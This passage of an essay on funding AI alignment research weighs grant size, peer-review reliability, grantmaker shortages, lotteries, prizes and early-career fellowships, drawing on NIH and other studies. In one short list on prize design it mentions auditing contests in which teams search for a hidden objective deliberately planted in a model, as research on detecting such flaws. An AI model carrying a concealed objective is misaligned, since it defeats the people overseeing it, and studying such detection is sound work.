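|---|---|---|---|
| Number of papers | 0.40 | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Total citations | 0.76 | 1.14 | 0.73 |
| Citations of the best paper | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.58 |
| Number of highly cited papers | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.43 |

Funding explained at most 28 per cent of the differences between researchers. Fortin and Currie also compared giving one researcher twice the average grant with giving two researchers an average grant each. They calculated that the single researcher's most cited paper would have 14 per cent fewer citations, on average, than the most cited paper by either of the two. The two would also produce 20 per cent more highly cited papers. Researchers whose grants grew between the two periods of the study did not publish more as a result.

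The evidence for diminishing returns is weaker for total citations, where none of the three values of b differed significantly from 1. Researchers with larger grants may also do more expensive work, although the science council expected most applicants to have normal costs. All of these grants were small by American standards. Fortin and Currie cite an analysis of NIH grants in which productivity levelled off once funding reached about $700,000 a year. *The NIH must reduce disparities in funding to maximize its return* similarly argues against very unequal funding, using two internal NIH studies of how much each extra dollar adds.

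Research groups also seem to gain little from growing beyond a modest size. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reviews the evidence and reports a threshold of about five to eight members, with no conclusive sign of economies of scale above it. Still, there are sometimes good reasons to concentrate money. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* notes that scientists' output varies enormously, that past performance predicts future performance fairly well, and that expensive shared facilities such as telescopes and supercomputers need large grants.

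These studies are mainly about how to divide a given sum, so they support the case against a single large programme but are much less informative about whether to increase the total. A funder who splits a tenfold budget into small grants needs many more capable recipients, and so runs into the model's limits on supply.

The best evidence on the total effect of research funding is more encouraging. *The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) classified every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five US agencies. It found that more money for non-defence research led to more innovation and higher business productivity in the long run, with implied returns of 140 to 210 per cent. This is compatible with the small effects Jacob and Lefgren found, since most of the benefit of research goes to people other than the scientist with the grant. But these returns are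 averages over many fields and decades, and they don't show what happens when one small field gets ten times its usual budget.

Economists are also beginning to model the intermediate steps. Conversable Economist's *How Much Does Federal R&D Pay Off* (2026) summarises a Congressional Budget Office working paper that estimates the effects of federal research in two ways. One treats knowledge as capital that produces returns over time and gradually loses value, and the other starts from how federal money changes the number and education of scientists.

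### What maturity could change

None of these studies compared mature fields with immature ones, so how a field's maturity affects this process is still conjecture. There are plausible reasons to expect an effect at each step.

Higher pay can quickly attract qualified researchers to a mature field, because it has degree courses and a pool of people with the right skills. A young field has few people who can teach newcomers. *How to turn money into AI safety?*, a 2021 post, argued that each new employee needs supervision from someone experienced, and that new organisations need founders whom funders already trust. It therefore expected the number of organisations to grow roughly exponentially at best, and urged existing ones to start expanding before the need became urgent.

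Maturity could also affect how easily researchers can divide the work. The genome project was easy to divide because everyone knew what a finished sequence would look like. In a comment on the 2021 post, Wentworth argued that alignment organisations can't take on many more people because they don't understand the problem well enough to break it into parts. For the same reason, he thought nobody could write a proper textbook. In the model, difficulty dividing the work would mean a low λ.

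Another commenter drew the opposite conclusion, arguing that if nobody knows which approach will work, a funder can send many people in different directions at once, for example by asking each to master a different body of literature. These people would need little supervision, and a standard curriculum might make them think too much alike. Wentworth agreed that this makes sense on a small scale, but he expected it to fail with large sums because people would start designing projects to impress the funder.

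The other commenter replied that scarce money may cause more of this behaviour, since applicants learn from each rejection to guess what funders want. The NIH figures partly support this, because scientists put more effort into applications after money became scarce. But the figures don't settle the question, because the NIH was funding a field with far better tests of success than AI safety has.

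Finally, in a mature field a larger share of results should be useful to other researchers. Every physicist on the bomb project could use a measurement of k from Fermi's group, but an alignment result may matter only to researchers who accept its assumptions.

| Step | What maturity might add | What researchers have measured |
|---|---|---|
| Money to people | Trained people to recruit | Effects on pay in whole professions, and the cost of moving medical scientists to new topics |
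| People to output | Tasks that a team can divide | Output by grant size and group size |
| Output to useful output | Results that others can build on | Citations, which are a rough substitute |

Economists could test the whole idea by combining a measure of consensus, such as the one Evans and colleagues derived from the language of articles, with data on sudden changes in different fields' budgets. No such study seems to exist.

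Funding for Alzheimer's research rose very fast while the field's leading theory was in dispute, but studies that isolate the effect of the extra money are hard to find. The theory is that clumps of a protein called amyloid start the disease, and critics have long complained that it left too little money for alternatives. NIH spending on Alzheimer's and related dementias went from about $630 million in 2015 to more than $3 billion in 2021. US regulators have since fully approved two drugs, lecanemab and donanemab, that remove amyloid and modestly slow the patient's decline. Companies were developing both before the surge, so the drugs are weak evidence of what the extra money achieved.

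### Whether more researchers could mean less progress

Wentworth thinks that expanding an immature field can reduce the useful share of its work so much that the extra output is nearly worthless. He argued this in the comments on his 2023 post and returned to it in *The Median Researcher Problem*. A field's best researchers may know that a method is bad, but most of the people who read and repeat the field's ideas are closer to average, so average researchers largely decide which ideas spread. His example is psychology before its replication crisis, in which scientists repeated well-known experiments and often failed to get the same results. He says the best psychologists knew enough statistics to recognise bad studies, but the studies became popular anyway.

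Wentworth expects that if a government put $100 billion into alignment, people whose projects were about alignment in name only would flood the field and soon make up more than 90 per cent of it. They would set its standards and advise its funders, and researchers with better ideas would have to work around the system to get money.

His main comparison was with cancer. In his account, politicians declared war on the disease and pumped money into research without knowing what to fund. He pointed out that cancer drugs pass clinical trials less often than other drugs, and thought it plausible that with a tenth of the funding, the pass rate would return to normal and patients would get roughly the same benefit.

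Published success rates allow a rough check. For trials between 2000 and 2015, Wong, Siah and Lo estimated that 3.4 per cent of cancer drug programmes led to an approved drug, compared with 20.9 per cent for all other diseases. If a tenfold cut in funding reduced 100 programmes to ten and raised their success rate to 20.9 per cent, the number of approved drugs would fall by almost two-fifths, from 3.4 to 2.1. The success rate would probably not rise that far, because cancer is hard to treat and companies have reason to test drugs that are unlikely to work on patients with few other options.

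Even in this favourable version of Wentworth's scenario, therefore, ten times the money produces about 1.6 times as many drugs. That return is low, similar to the top row of the model's table, but well above zero.

Useful output would fall only if the newcomers also hindered the good researchers, by taking their money, misleading their students or making their results too hard to find. If 300 good researchers keep working and 3,000 bad ones join them, the useful share drops sharply but the good work still gets done. In the model, a tenfold budget at an elasticity of 1 raises output 2.4 times, so the useful share would have to fall by more than 58 per cent for the field to produce less useful work than at the start. Dilution alone can't cause that, because the original researchers' results still count.

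Wentworth does claim that this happens. He compares it to marking the tree where treasure is buried with a ribbon, then returning to find a ribbon on every tree. His claim depends on average researchers being unable to recognise good work, which several commenters on *The Median Researcher Problem* doubted. One thought influence is much more concentrated than Wentworth assumes, with perhaps a fifth of researchers having most of it. Another suggested that laboratory heads matter more than the median researcher because they decide which practices to reward. A third pointed out that average engineers copy the best ones because anyone can see whose machine works.

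*Do Scientific Advancements Lean on the Shoulders of Giants?* used citations as an indirect test of whether top research rests on a mass of ordinary work, an idea often credited to the philosopher José Ortega y Gasset. It found that highly cited papers cite other highly cited papers more often than less cited papers do. Leading researchers therefore seem able to find one another's work in a very large literature. But if Wentworth is right that bad ideas become popular, citations are a poor guide to a paper's quality, and the study can't rule that out.

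One commenter on the 2023 post objected that large, inefficient fields still produce more than tiny ones, and that three hundred perfectly coordinated people would achieve far less against cancer than today's wasteful system does. Another noted that alignment had fewer researchers than linguistics, itself a small field, so it was probably nowhere near the size at which more funding stops helping. Another reply was that machine learning has grown very large and still makes good progress, possibly because its researchers get enough feedback from experiments.

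Wentworth answered that cancer research has a good test, because clinical trials eventually expose a useless drug, even a fashionable one. He thinks alignment researchers lack such a test for the most dangerous problems, because developers can fix a danger without much research if it shows up clearly in an experiment. On his view, money for the testable parts of the field could help those parts but still draw people away from the ones that matter most.

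He was less certain about the overall effect than his comparisons suggest. He was confident that a huge amount of poorly directed money would do at most a tenth of the good that simple multiplication implies. He considered it an open question whether the money would do net harm before accounting for capability spillover, but expected a clearly negative result once spillover was included. Someone who thinks a programme could limit spillover can therefore accept most of his argument about quality and still favour more funding. His argument also concerns funders who can't judge the work, so it applies less to areas such as monitoring AI agents, where the experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues largely agreed on importance and tractability.

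### The price of safety research

Hardly anyone has tried to estimate what a unit of AI safety research costs. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published cost-effectiveness models of student programmes, competitions and academic events, including some of its own. It measured benefits in quality-adjusted research years, or years of work weighted by the researcher's ability and the topic's relevance to safety. The estimates ranged from a few of these years per million dollars for some student programmes to thousands for events at a large machine-learning conference.

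The range is so wide largely because the events were cheap and the Center for AI Safety assumed they would lead some established researchers to change topic. Myers's results are a reason to be cautious about that assumption. The models are now mainly of historical interest. Because they measured effort instead of results, they could not have shown how much useful research a million dollars bought, even with accurate inputs.

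Later figures are mostly counts of people and money. In *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety, with the number growing by roughly a fifth each year. If each person costs $500,000 a year, including computing and overheads, the $1 billion that Coefficient Giving expects to commit in 2026 would pay for 2,000 people for a year. At McAleese's growth rate, the field would take more than six years to reach that size.

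The mismatch is smaller than it looks, because not all of that money is for technical research or for a single year's work. But unless the field grows much faster than it did before 2025, much of any further increase will have to go to higher pay or computing, or remain unspent. None of these figures measures output. The tractability scores in the survey by O'Brien and colleagues come closest, but they are forecasts of what an extra $10 million could achieve in two years, and nobody can compare them with two years of results before the winter of 2026–27.

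## Choosing what to fund when experts disagree

A funder who accepts the experts' tractability scores still has to choose particular people and projects. Alignment has no equivalent of a clinical trial, so it is hard to tell afterwards whether the choice was right.

Whether reviewers can check results affects how applicants spend their time. Suppose a researcher has a spare month before a deadline and can either test her method on harder cases or make her proposal more persuasive. Testing is the better use of the month if reviewers can check the results. Otherwise, persuasive proposals get funded more often, and a researcher who reports a flaw in her own method hurts her chances. The field can then drift towards work that looks good to reviewers, even if everyone is honest. Grantmakers also learn slowly when results can't be checked, because they seldom discover which of their past grants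 were mistakes.

### How far reviewers agree

Most public research money goes through peer review, in which scientists score one another's proposals. At the NIH, two to five reviewers read each application closely and score it from 1 (best) to 9. A panel of about 20 then discusses the applications with better scores, and the agency funds them roughly in order of average score until the money runs out.

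Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, recreated the NIH review process with 43 reviewers and 25 real applications. They found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. The outcome seemed to depend more on who reviewed an application than on what it proposed. Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, reports that each reviewer was consistent, but that reviewers disagreed about what score a given number of weaknesses deserved.

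Discussion led the reviewers on each panel to a shared view, but different panels reached different views. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, report agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. Agreement between individual reviewers was 0.08 at the start. After the panels met, it rose to 0.67 within each panel but was −0.05 between panels.

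Danielle Li and Leila Agha reached a much more favourable conclusion in 2015. They studied more than 130,000 NIH grants awarded between 1980 and 2008 and found that reviewers' scores helped predict a grant's results beyond what the applicant's record could. Among applicants with similar records, a score about ten percentile points worse was associated with 15 per cent fewer citations and 22 per cent fewer papers in the most cited 0.1 per cent.

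These findings are compatible. All of Pier's 25 applications had won NIH money, some immediately and some after revision, so they were all fairly good. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between proposals. If the proposals hardly differ, that share is close to zero however careful the reviewers are. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, examined 2,076 NIH applications across the full range of quality and found a reliability of 0.34 for a single reviewer. When they kept only the best-scored two-thirds, the estimate fell to zero.

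Averaging several reviews helps. If one reviewer has reliability r, the average of n independent reviewers has

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With an r of 0.34 and three reviewers, R is 0.61, which Erosheva and colleagues consider good.

Li and Agha's effect is also small next to the differences between grants. The papers from an average grant in their data had 291 citations, with a standard deviation of 574. A 15 per cent drop is about 44 citations, a difference that is detectable in a study of 130,000 grants but hardly useful to a panel choosing between two proposals. Fang, Bowen and Casadevall's 2016 paper, *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalysed the grants that had scored in the top 20 per cent, where most funding decisions now fall. Scores explained about 1 per cent of the variation in productivity. Only the top 2 per cent stood out, and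 even among grants with a perfect percentile score, 17 per cent produced no citations.

Reviewers can therefore reject weak proposals and recognise a few exceptional ones, but their ranking of the good proposals in between is mostly noise. This matters more when money is scarce. *Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) relates the rate of wrongly chosen proposals to reviewer reliability. A simple version of the calculation treats a proposal's true quality as the average opinion of a very large panel and assumes that quality and scores follow bell curves. At a reliability of 0.61, if a funder supports the best-scored half of proposals, about 79 per cent of the winners belong in the top half. If there is money for only a tenth, just 54 per cent of the winners belong in the top tenth.

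All of this assumes that a very large panel would be right. Reviewers can agree and still be wrong, as a group of alchemists scoring one another's proposals might have done. Citations don't solve this problem, because the people who cite a paper often share the assumptions of the people who funded it. No one appears to have measured how reliably reviewers score alignment proposals. Reliability would probably depend on the topic, since O'Brien and colleagues found close agreement on monitoring AI agents and near-polarisation on building verifiable systems.

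### Using disagreement instead of averaging it away

Better reviewers would not obviously help. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and traced only 3.1 per cent of the disagreement to reviewers who were habitually harsh or generous. Much more depended on the particular application. Outside specialists disagreed slightly more than general panel members, contrary to the researchers' expectations. The researchers think clearer criteria would bring modest gains. More reviewers would also help, but at the single-reviewer reliabilities they cite, a funder would need between 6 and 15 for each application to reach the usual reliability standard of 0.75. That would be a heavy burden for a field with about 600 full-time technical researchers.

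Language models could supply extra reviews cheaply. But *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement between human reviewers limits how closely any other system can match them. A funder could still use a model to find factual errors, but would need to test it against a record of correct answers before trusting it to judge which alignment approach is most promising.

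Some of the disagreement may be worth keeping. Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) argue in *Choose Your Moments* that ranking projects by average score works against novel ideas, which tend to divide reviewers. They showed successful biomedical scientists real project abstracts with invented sets of scores and asked which ones to fund. The scientists would accept a slightly lower average score for more disagreement among reviewers, especially those closest to a project's subject. Using the specialists' preferences would have changed about 10 per cent of funding decisions. The experiment measured only scientists' preferences, so it can't show whether disputed projects turn out better.

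In a second experiment, Carson and colleagues varied the budget. Participants dropped the disputed projects first when it shrank and added few of them when it grew. If alignment grantmakers behave the same way, a much larger budget will not broaden the range of approaches on its own, and the funder would need a rule that does. For example, each grantmaker could have a sum to spend on projects that colleagues think are mistaken. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has a similar process, which favours projects that at least one adviser is excited about over projects that all of them merely like.

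### Too few people to choose

Any rule for choosing grants needs people to apply it, and AI safety has very few of them. One estimate from 2026 puts the number of people doing serious grantmaking in the field at 30 to 60 worldwide. In May 2026 Coefficient Giving told applicants for its AI teams that a new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and plausibly more than $100 million. It said that if it hired one person fewer, that money would usually go unspent for another year. The organisation had an interest in making the job sound important, but it had also extended the deadline because too few people had applied.

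Scott Alexander, a blogger who has sometimes chosen grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, found this hard to believe. He could immediately name five organisations that he thought could each use another $10 million well, including Apollo Research and METR, which measures what AI systems can do. The fund hires temporary grantmakers who investigate for a month or two and then award millions of dollars using common sense. Alexander argued that Coefficient could do the same if this approach works, and that the fund should stop if it doesn't.

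A grantmaker at Coefficient replied that a good organisation can have a funding gap for several reasons. It may want other donors so that it doesn't depend on one. Its extra projects may be worthwhile but fall below Coefficient's standard. Coefficient may have funded it recently and be unable to investigate a new request every few months, or its request may still be in the queue. The grantmaker added that the new staff would spend much of their time finding gaps in the field and recruiting founders to fill them, which takes far longer than answering applications.

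Part of this reply supports Alexander. If good organisations are waiting for funding, topping up past grants would put money to use quickly without much new judgement. New donors could also help groups that want to diversify, with little investigation. The reply is more convincing about new organisations, because they have no past grants to top up. Alexander's evidence shows that the field can absorb tens of millions more with little effort, but it is weaker evidence that the field could absorb billions.

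Coefficient's technical AI safety team had three investigators in 2025 and evaluated more than $140 million in grants, or about $47 million per investigator. If AI safety received $3.7 billion a year, a tenth of the annual giving that Ransohoff's estimate implied, the field would need almost 80 investigators to evaluate it at the same rate. A large grant takes more work than a small one, but not in proportion to its size, so a funder short of staff has a reason to make large grants even if small ones would produce better research. About 23 grants the size of Resolution's would use up the $3.7 billion.

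Coefficient Giving has moved in this direction. It reports that most of the grants above $20 million it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. It has also shortened its investigations, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator. It approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after their first conversation. He is setting up an institute to draw leading mathematicians into AI safety. Even after these changes, Coefficient named staff time as the main limit on its work.

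Faster decisions are less reliable, though nobody has measured by how much in AI safety grantmaking. If grantmakers were as reliable as NIH reviewers, going from three independent judgements to two would lower reliability from 0.61 to 0.51. The real loss could be larger, because the second person usually works from the first one's account, or smaller, because grantmakers talk to applicants and know their past work. But delay also reduces a grant's value. If a funder thinks only the next three years matter, a four-month investigation uses up a ninth of that time, so it has to make the grant at least an eighth more valuable to justify the delay. An investigation would rarely add that much to a small renewal, but it might for a grant that founds a new institute, because the institute's first director and research plan could shape many later decisions.

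### Ten approaches or one

Suppose a funder can divide a budget equally among ten approaches to alignment, each with a 5 per cent chance of success, or give all of it to one. If the ten are independent, the chance that all fail is 0.95 multiplied by itself ten times, or about 60 per cent. The chance that at least one works is therefore

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent

Giving all the money to a single approach is better only if that raises its chance of success above 40 per cent, so ten times the money would have to multiply its chance by eight. That requires a scaling exponent (b) above 0.9, whereas Fortin and Currie's highest estimate for highly cited papers, in their study of Canadian grants, was 0.43. The grants they studied were too small to settle what happens at this scale, but an advocate of one programme has to explain why returns would diminish so little.

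Independence is a strong assumption because several approaches may rely on the same belief, such as that tests on today's models carry over to much more capable ones. In the table, every approach has a 5 per cent chance overall, and only the connections between them change.

| How the ten approaches are connected | Chance that at least one works |
|---|---|
| Independent | 40% |
| All need one assumption that has a 50% chance of being true | 33% |
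| All need one assumption that has a 20% chance of being true | 19% |
| Five need one such 20% assumption and five need another | 28% |
| All succeed or fail together | 5% |

In the third row, adding more projects hardly helps, because even a hundred approaches could not raise the chance of success above 20 per cent if they all relied on that assumption. Moving half the money to projects that rely on a different one would be much better. Correlation lowers the chance that the single programme has to beat from 40 per cent to 19, but if the programme relies on the same assumption, its own chance can't be above 20 per cent either. To beat 19 per cent, it would have to be almost certain to succeed whenever the assumption was true.

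A better argument for concentrating funds is that each approach may need a minimum amount of money to be useful. Suppose each needs a fifth of the budget to have any chance of working, perhaps because its experiments require very large models. Ten equal grants would then achieve nothing. Funding five approaches at the minimum, each with a 5 per cent chance, would give a 23 per cent chance that at least one works, so a single programme would need a higher chance than that to be the better choice. Funding a handful of teams well is often best, and Groves did this in the search for bomb material.

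The calculation also assumes that someone will recognise the approach that works. If all ten produce plausible results and developers can't tell which is sound, they might as well choose at random, and their chance of choosing a sound one returns to 5 per cent. Researchers may combine several partial successes, which would improve the odds. But much of the benefit of funding many approaches depends on having good tests, so a funder who favours independent grants should also pay for research on them.

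### Between one programme and many small grants

Britain's Alignment Project awards many small grants through one selection process. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects. Grants averaged roughly £450,000 and ranged from £50,000 to £1 million. Researchers could also get computing power and help from an alignment specialist, which makes it easier for people from other fields to take part. The topics include cryptography, game theory and cognitive science, so some projects probably rely on different assumptions from the work inside AI companies.

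Other funders can add money without repeating the reviews. OpenAI gave $7.5 million, about a fifth of the total, to fund more of the proposals that had already passed expert review. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues for foundational and "uncorrelated" work because nobody knows which approaches will last. Pooling money saves scarce grantmaking time, but it also exposes every contributor's money to one group's mistakes, and the involvement of several AI companies may create conflicts of interest.

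A programme of this kind works best when many capable people have ideas that cost less than a million pounds to try, and it would be hard to expand to billions. At the Alignment Project's average grant size, $3.7 billion would pay for about 6,000 grants a year, or ten for every full-time technical researcher in the field. The UK AI Security Institute also said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A researcher who leaves a secure job for a one-year project needs to know whether there will be a second round.

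**Focused research organisations** suit work that is too big for a university laboratory and not profitable enough for a company. They are non-profit start-ups with a full-time team, a limited life of about five years and a single product, such as a dataset or research tool. Convergent Research, an American non-profit, has helped to launch several, including one that develops Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs. This approach gives a team central direction without imposing it on the whole field, but the founders have to know what they are building. In AI safety, it would suit a shared set of models with known hidden flaws, on which anyone could test a detection method, but not a theory of how goals form during training, because nobody could draw up a five-year schedule for that.

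A funder who is less sure can release the money in stages. If projects cost $100 million each and have a 5 per cent chance of success, a budget of $300 million pays for three, with a 14 per cent chance that at least one works. If the first $10 million of each project pays for a trial that identifies four-fifths of the failures and never rejects a success, most projects stop early, so the same budget covers about nine and the chance rises to 37 per cent. But if the trial stops four-fifths of the projects at random, the chance falls to about 10 per cent, which is lower than without stages.

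Staged funding suits work with informative early results, such as monitoring tools. In disputed theoretical work, it may lead researchers to produce whatever the next review rewards. For that work, the funder could instead check whether the team has answered the questions it set itself, even if the answers count against its approach.

Funders who doubt that reviewers can reliably rank good proposals can use a lottery instead. Reviewers first remove the weak proposals, and the funder chooses at random from the rest. Hamilton reports that the Wisconsin researchers behind the NIH experiment suggested such a system, and Fang and colleagues recommended it for a similar reason. They noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used one in its Explorer Grants. A lottery saves the time reviewers would spend on distinctions they can't make reliably, and it gives unfashionable ideas an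 equal chance once they pass the first cut. Because the winners are chosen at random, the funder can also compare them with the losers later to get good evidence of what the grants achieved.

A funder that uses a lottery still needs reviewers who agree on which proposals are sound, and in alignment even that can be disputed. It should also limit the number of entries per person, or applicants will send in many low-effort proposals. A lottery can only choose among the proposals submitted, so it would do nothing about the missing organisations that Coefficient wants to create. It also has little point if the funder has enough money for every good applicant.

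### Paying for results

Grants pay a team in advance. Under **pull funding**, the funder names a result and pays whoever delivers it. Li (2015) compares the two for medical research in *How Effective is Peer Review?* In her account, pull funding gives people "incentives to pursue highest potential projects", while her concern about grants is whether the government can pick winners. Her example of pull funding is the patent, which raises prices afterwards and encourages only work that will sell. A prize that requires the winner to publish the method avoids the higher prices, and a donor can offer one for work with no commercial market.

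Prizes can attract people a grantmaker has never heard of. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a three-person craft into space twice within two weeks. By 2004, 26 teams had spent a total of more than $100 million. That same year, the US military research agency DARPA offered $1 million for a driverless car that could cross 142 miles of desert. None got far, but five vehicles finished a similar course the following year, when the prize was $2 million. Nobody needed to agree on how to build a driverless car, because anyone could see whether a car had finished the course.

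A purchase commitment is a promise to buy a product in quantity once it exists. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion to top up the price of vaccines against pneumococcal disease in poor countries. Three vaccines qualified, and more than 225 million children had received one by 2024. Companies already sold an earlier version in rich countries and were far along in developing better ones, so the commitment paid mainly for supply rather than discovery. Ransohoff, who estimated the coming donations from AI shareholders, launched a similar $925 million commitment for removing carbon dioxide from the air.

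Both methods depend on a result that the funder can describe in advance and a judge can check. If the description is slightly wrong, contestants will satisfy the wording instead of the purpose. Some AI safety problems come close to meeting this condition:

- **Protecting model weights:** professional attackers get a fixed budget and several months to steal them.
- **Finding planted flaws:** one team trains a model with a hidden objective and others try to discover it. Anthropic ran such an exercise in 2025, and three of four teams succeeded.
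- **Proving a stated theorem:** a computer can check the proof, although researchers may dispute whether the theorem matters for real systems.
- **Building audit tools:** donors promise to subsidise the first buyers of a tool that meets a published standard.

Judges can score a contest to find a hidden objective that was deliberately planted in a model, because they know the right answer. They have no such answer for a goal that arises by itself during training, and methods that find planted goals may miss it. A prize can therefore pay for better detection of known flaws without showing whether the method works on the flaws people fear most.

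Prizes also make contestants bear the financial risk of failure, which rules out many students and small groups unless someone gives them a grant first. Competitors have a reason to keep useful results from one another until the contest is over. For the vaguer problems, prizes don't save much expert labour. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, offered prizes for ways to make an AI system report what it knows. It received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000 for promising ideas, but none was a full solution. Its own researchers judged the entries by looking for a case in which each one would fail. The Salon commentary suggested a billion-dollar prize for a complete solution to alignment. Its judges would need to rule out every such case, and nobody yet knows how to do that.

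## Early-career researchers or established ones

Nobody can yet specify a full solution to alignment well enough to offer a prize for it, so funders mostly have to bet on people, either newcomers or scientists who have already proved themselves elsewhere. Dan Goodman, a professor at Imperial College London who builds computer models of the brain, argues for newcomers in the same Transmitter opinion piece that criticises the Human Brain Project.

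Goodman writes that 100 neuroscientists might give 50 different answers if asked what a very large project should produce. Some want a map of every connection in the brain, while others want recordings of the whole brain or large simulations. He expects most neuroscientists would think any one of these was the wrong choice, but a large project would have to pick one. The vision would surely come from a senior figure, and would probably be a bigger version of an idea that funders had already supported for decades. Junior researchers would join because the money was there, and would spend their most energetic years filling gaps in someone else's plan. Goodman argues that when any single idea is likely to fail, a field should try more of them, so it needs more people who are free to pursue their own.

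He thinks young scientists already wait too long for that freedom. American biomedical researchers usually count as independent once they win an R01, the NIH's standard grant for a scientist's own project. Goodman says the average age at first R01 rose from about 35 in 1980 to 44 in 2020. *The effects of aging of scientists on their publication and citation patterns* (Gingras, Larivière and colleagues, 2008) reports a similar rise for first NIH grants, from 34.3 in 1970 to 41.7 in 2004. For someone who retires at 65, the change since 1980 cuts the independent part of a career from 30 years to 21.

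Goodman would fund junior scientists directly, without making them win competitions that senior scientists judge. Senior scientists would offer advice, which the juniors could ignore. He would still pay for what he calls medium bets, such as Neuropixels, a probe for recording from neurons whose original version cost $5.5 million. He notes that Newton was 24 when he invented calculus and Einstein 26 when he formulated special relativity. Famous cases like these are weak evidence, and his own list includes Francis Crick, who was 37 and still finishing his doctorate when he helped discover the structure of DNA.

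### How much of this applies to alignment

Like neuroscientists, alignment researchers lack consensus about methods, so Goodman's starting point holds, but his description of the senior figure fits less well. Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant, the $160 million for Resolution, went to an organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, one of the field's established researchers. In 2018 Irving co-wrote a paper proposing that two AI systems debate each other so that a person can judge which is right. This is the kind of grant Goodman worries about. But ideas in alignment are rarely more than about ten years old, and none has had decades of generous funding, so a large grant may be the first proper trial of one.

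The long wait for independence hardly exists in alignment. Many people in the field lead projects in their twenties, because they need a computer and some cloud credits rather than a laboratory. They more often struggle with short grants and uncertainty about the next one.

Goodman's warning that juniors follow the money applies to small programmes as well as large ones. Most training programmes in AI safety place a newcomer with an experienced researcher, who usually proposes the topic or helps to choose it. A funder could put a billion dollars into such programmes and still have hundreds of people working on a few senior researchers' ideas. Anyone who supports early-career funding because it brings in new approaches should also ask that the researchers be free to pursue their own ideas.

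The argument that early-career researchers have more working years ahead of them is also weaker if dangerous AI systems are close. If those systems are three years away, a 25-year-old and a 60-year-old both have three years to contribute, and either may need to spend one of those years learning the field. The case for favoring early-career researchers then has to rest on something else, such as lower pay, fresher ideas or fewer commitments to existing approaches.

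### Funding people for longer

The best-known evidence for giving scientists freedom comes from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity that funds biomedical researchers for years at a time and lets them change direction. It tolerates early failure and tends to be lenient at its first review. In *Incentives and Creativity*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso (2011) compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed in the 1990s with 393 others who had won prestigious early-career prizes. The comparison group relied mainly on NIH grants, which have shorter review cycles and pay for defined projects.

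Azoulay and colleagues weighted the comparison group so that its earlier record resembled that of the HHMI scientists. After their appointment, the HHMI scientists published 39 per cent more papers than the comparison group, and 96 per cent more papers in the top 1 per cent by citations. They also published 35 per cent more papers that drew fewer citations than their own least-cited earlier paper. The increase in both highly cited and poorly cited papers suggests that the HHMI scientists took more risks.

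Nintil, a blog that covers research funding, calls the effect huge and perhaps too good to be true. HHMI appointments bring prestige and generous budgets as well as freedom, and weighting can't fully separate their effects. Everyone in the study, including the comparison group, was outstanding before it began. Nintil notes that Azoulay is unsure how well the model would work on a larger scale. The study is therefore good evidence about how to fund excellent people who already run laboratories, but it provides little evidence about how to fund a recent graduate with no record.

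Freedom to fail also depends on a review at the end. HHMI's reviewers can broadly agree on whether five years of biology research was good. In the disputed parts of alignment, reviewers might disagree as much at the end as they did at the start.

*Alignment Fellowship*, an online proposal from a donor, would give about three people two years of funding to work on whatever they saw fit. It is modelled on the investor Peter Thiel's fellowships for young people. The donor argued that applying for grants distracts researchers and pushes them towards work that others find easy to judge. He suggested letting every member of the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, vote on the winners, and asked whether the $200,000 that Thiel pays was the right amount.

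The replies were keener on the grants than on the vote. Several people expected it to become a popularity contest that rewarded self-promotion. Their alternatives included:

- **Secret nominators:** about ten experts with different views each suggest candidates, without knowing who the others are.
- **Weighted trust:** researchers rate one another's judgement, and a rating counts for more if it comes from someone whom others rate highly.
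- **A market:** traders bet on which applicants a respected but busy researcher would choose, and the funder supports the favourites.

One reader objected that the market would pay for imitations of the chosen researcher and penalize anyone who explored that person's blind spots. Weighted trust has a milder version of this problem, since the first people in the network heavily influence everyone else's score. Secret nominators seem the best fit for a field with rival schools, so long as the funder picks nominators from several schools and doesn't require them to agree.

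One small donor thought that $75,000 a year would get most of the benefit, and that even $20,000 to $25,000 a year for three years would free many people from worry. The donor had once paid $12,000 for about a year of study by a mathematician who later discovered "glitch tokens", odd strings of text that make language models behave erratically. The post about them was for a while among the most popular on the Alignment Forum. That is a remarkable return on $12,000, but it is only one grant, and the donor chose the example.

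### What an early grant changes

Governments have made early-career grants for long enough that researchers can trace what happened to applicants who just missed one. Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt (2018), in *The Matthew effect in science funding*, studied a Dutch programme that awards grants of €250,000 to recent PhDs. Reviewers score the applicants, and everyone above a cut-off gets a grant. The study compares applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, as Jacob and Lefgren did for NIH grants.

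The grant made no detectable difference to their publications or citations, but it had a large effect on their careers:

| Later outcome | Narrow losers | Narrow winners |
|---|---|---|
| Applied for a mid-career grant | 40% | 59% |
| Won a mid-career grant | 10% | 26% |
| Full professor after 10 to 16 years | 19% | 28% |

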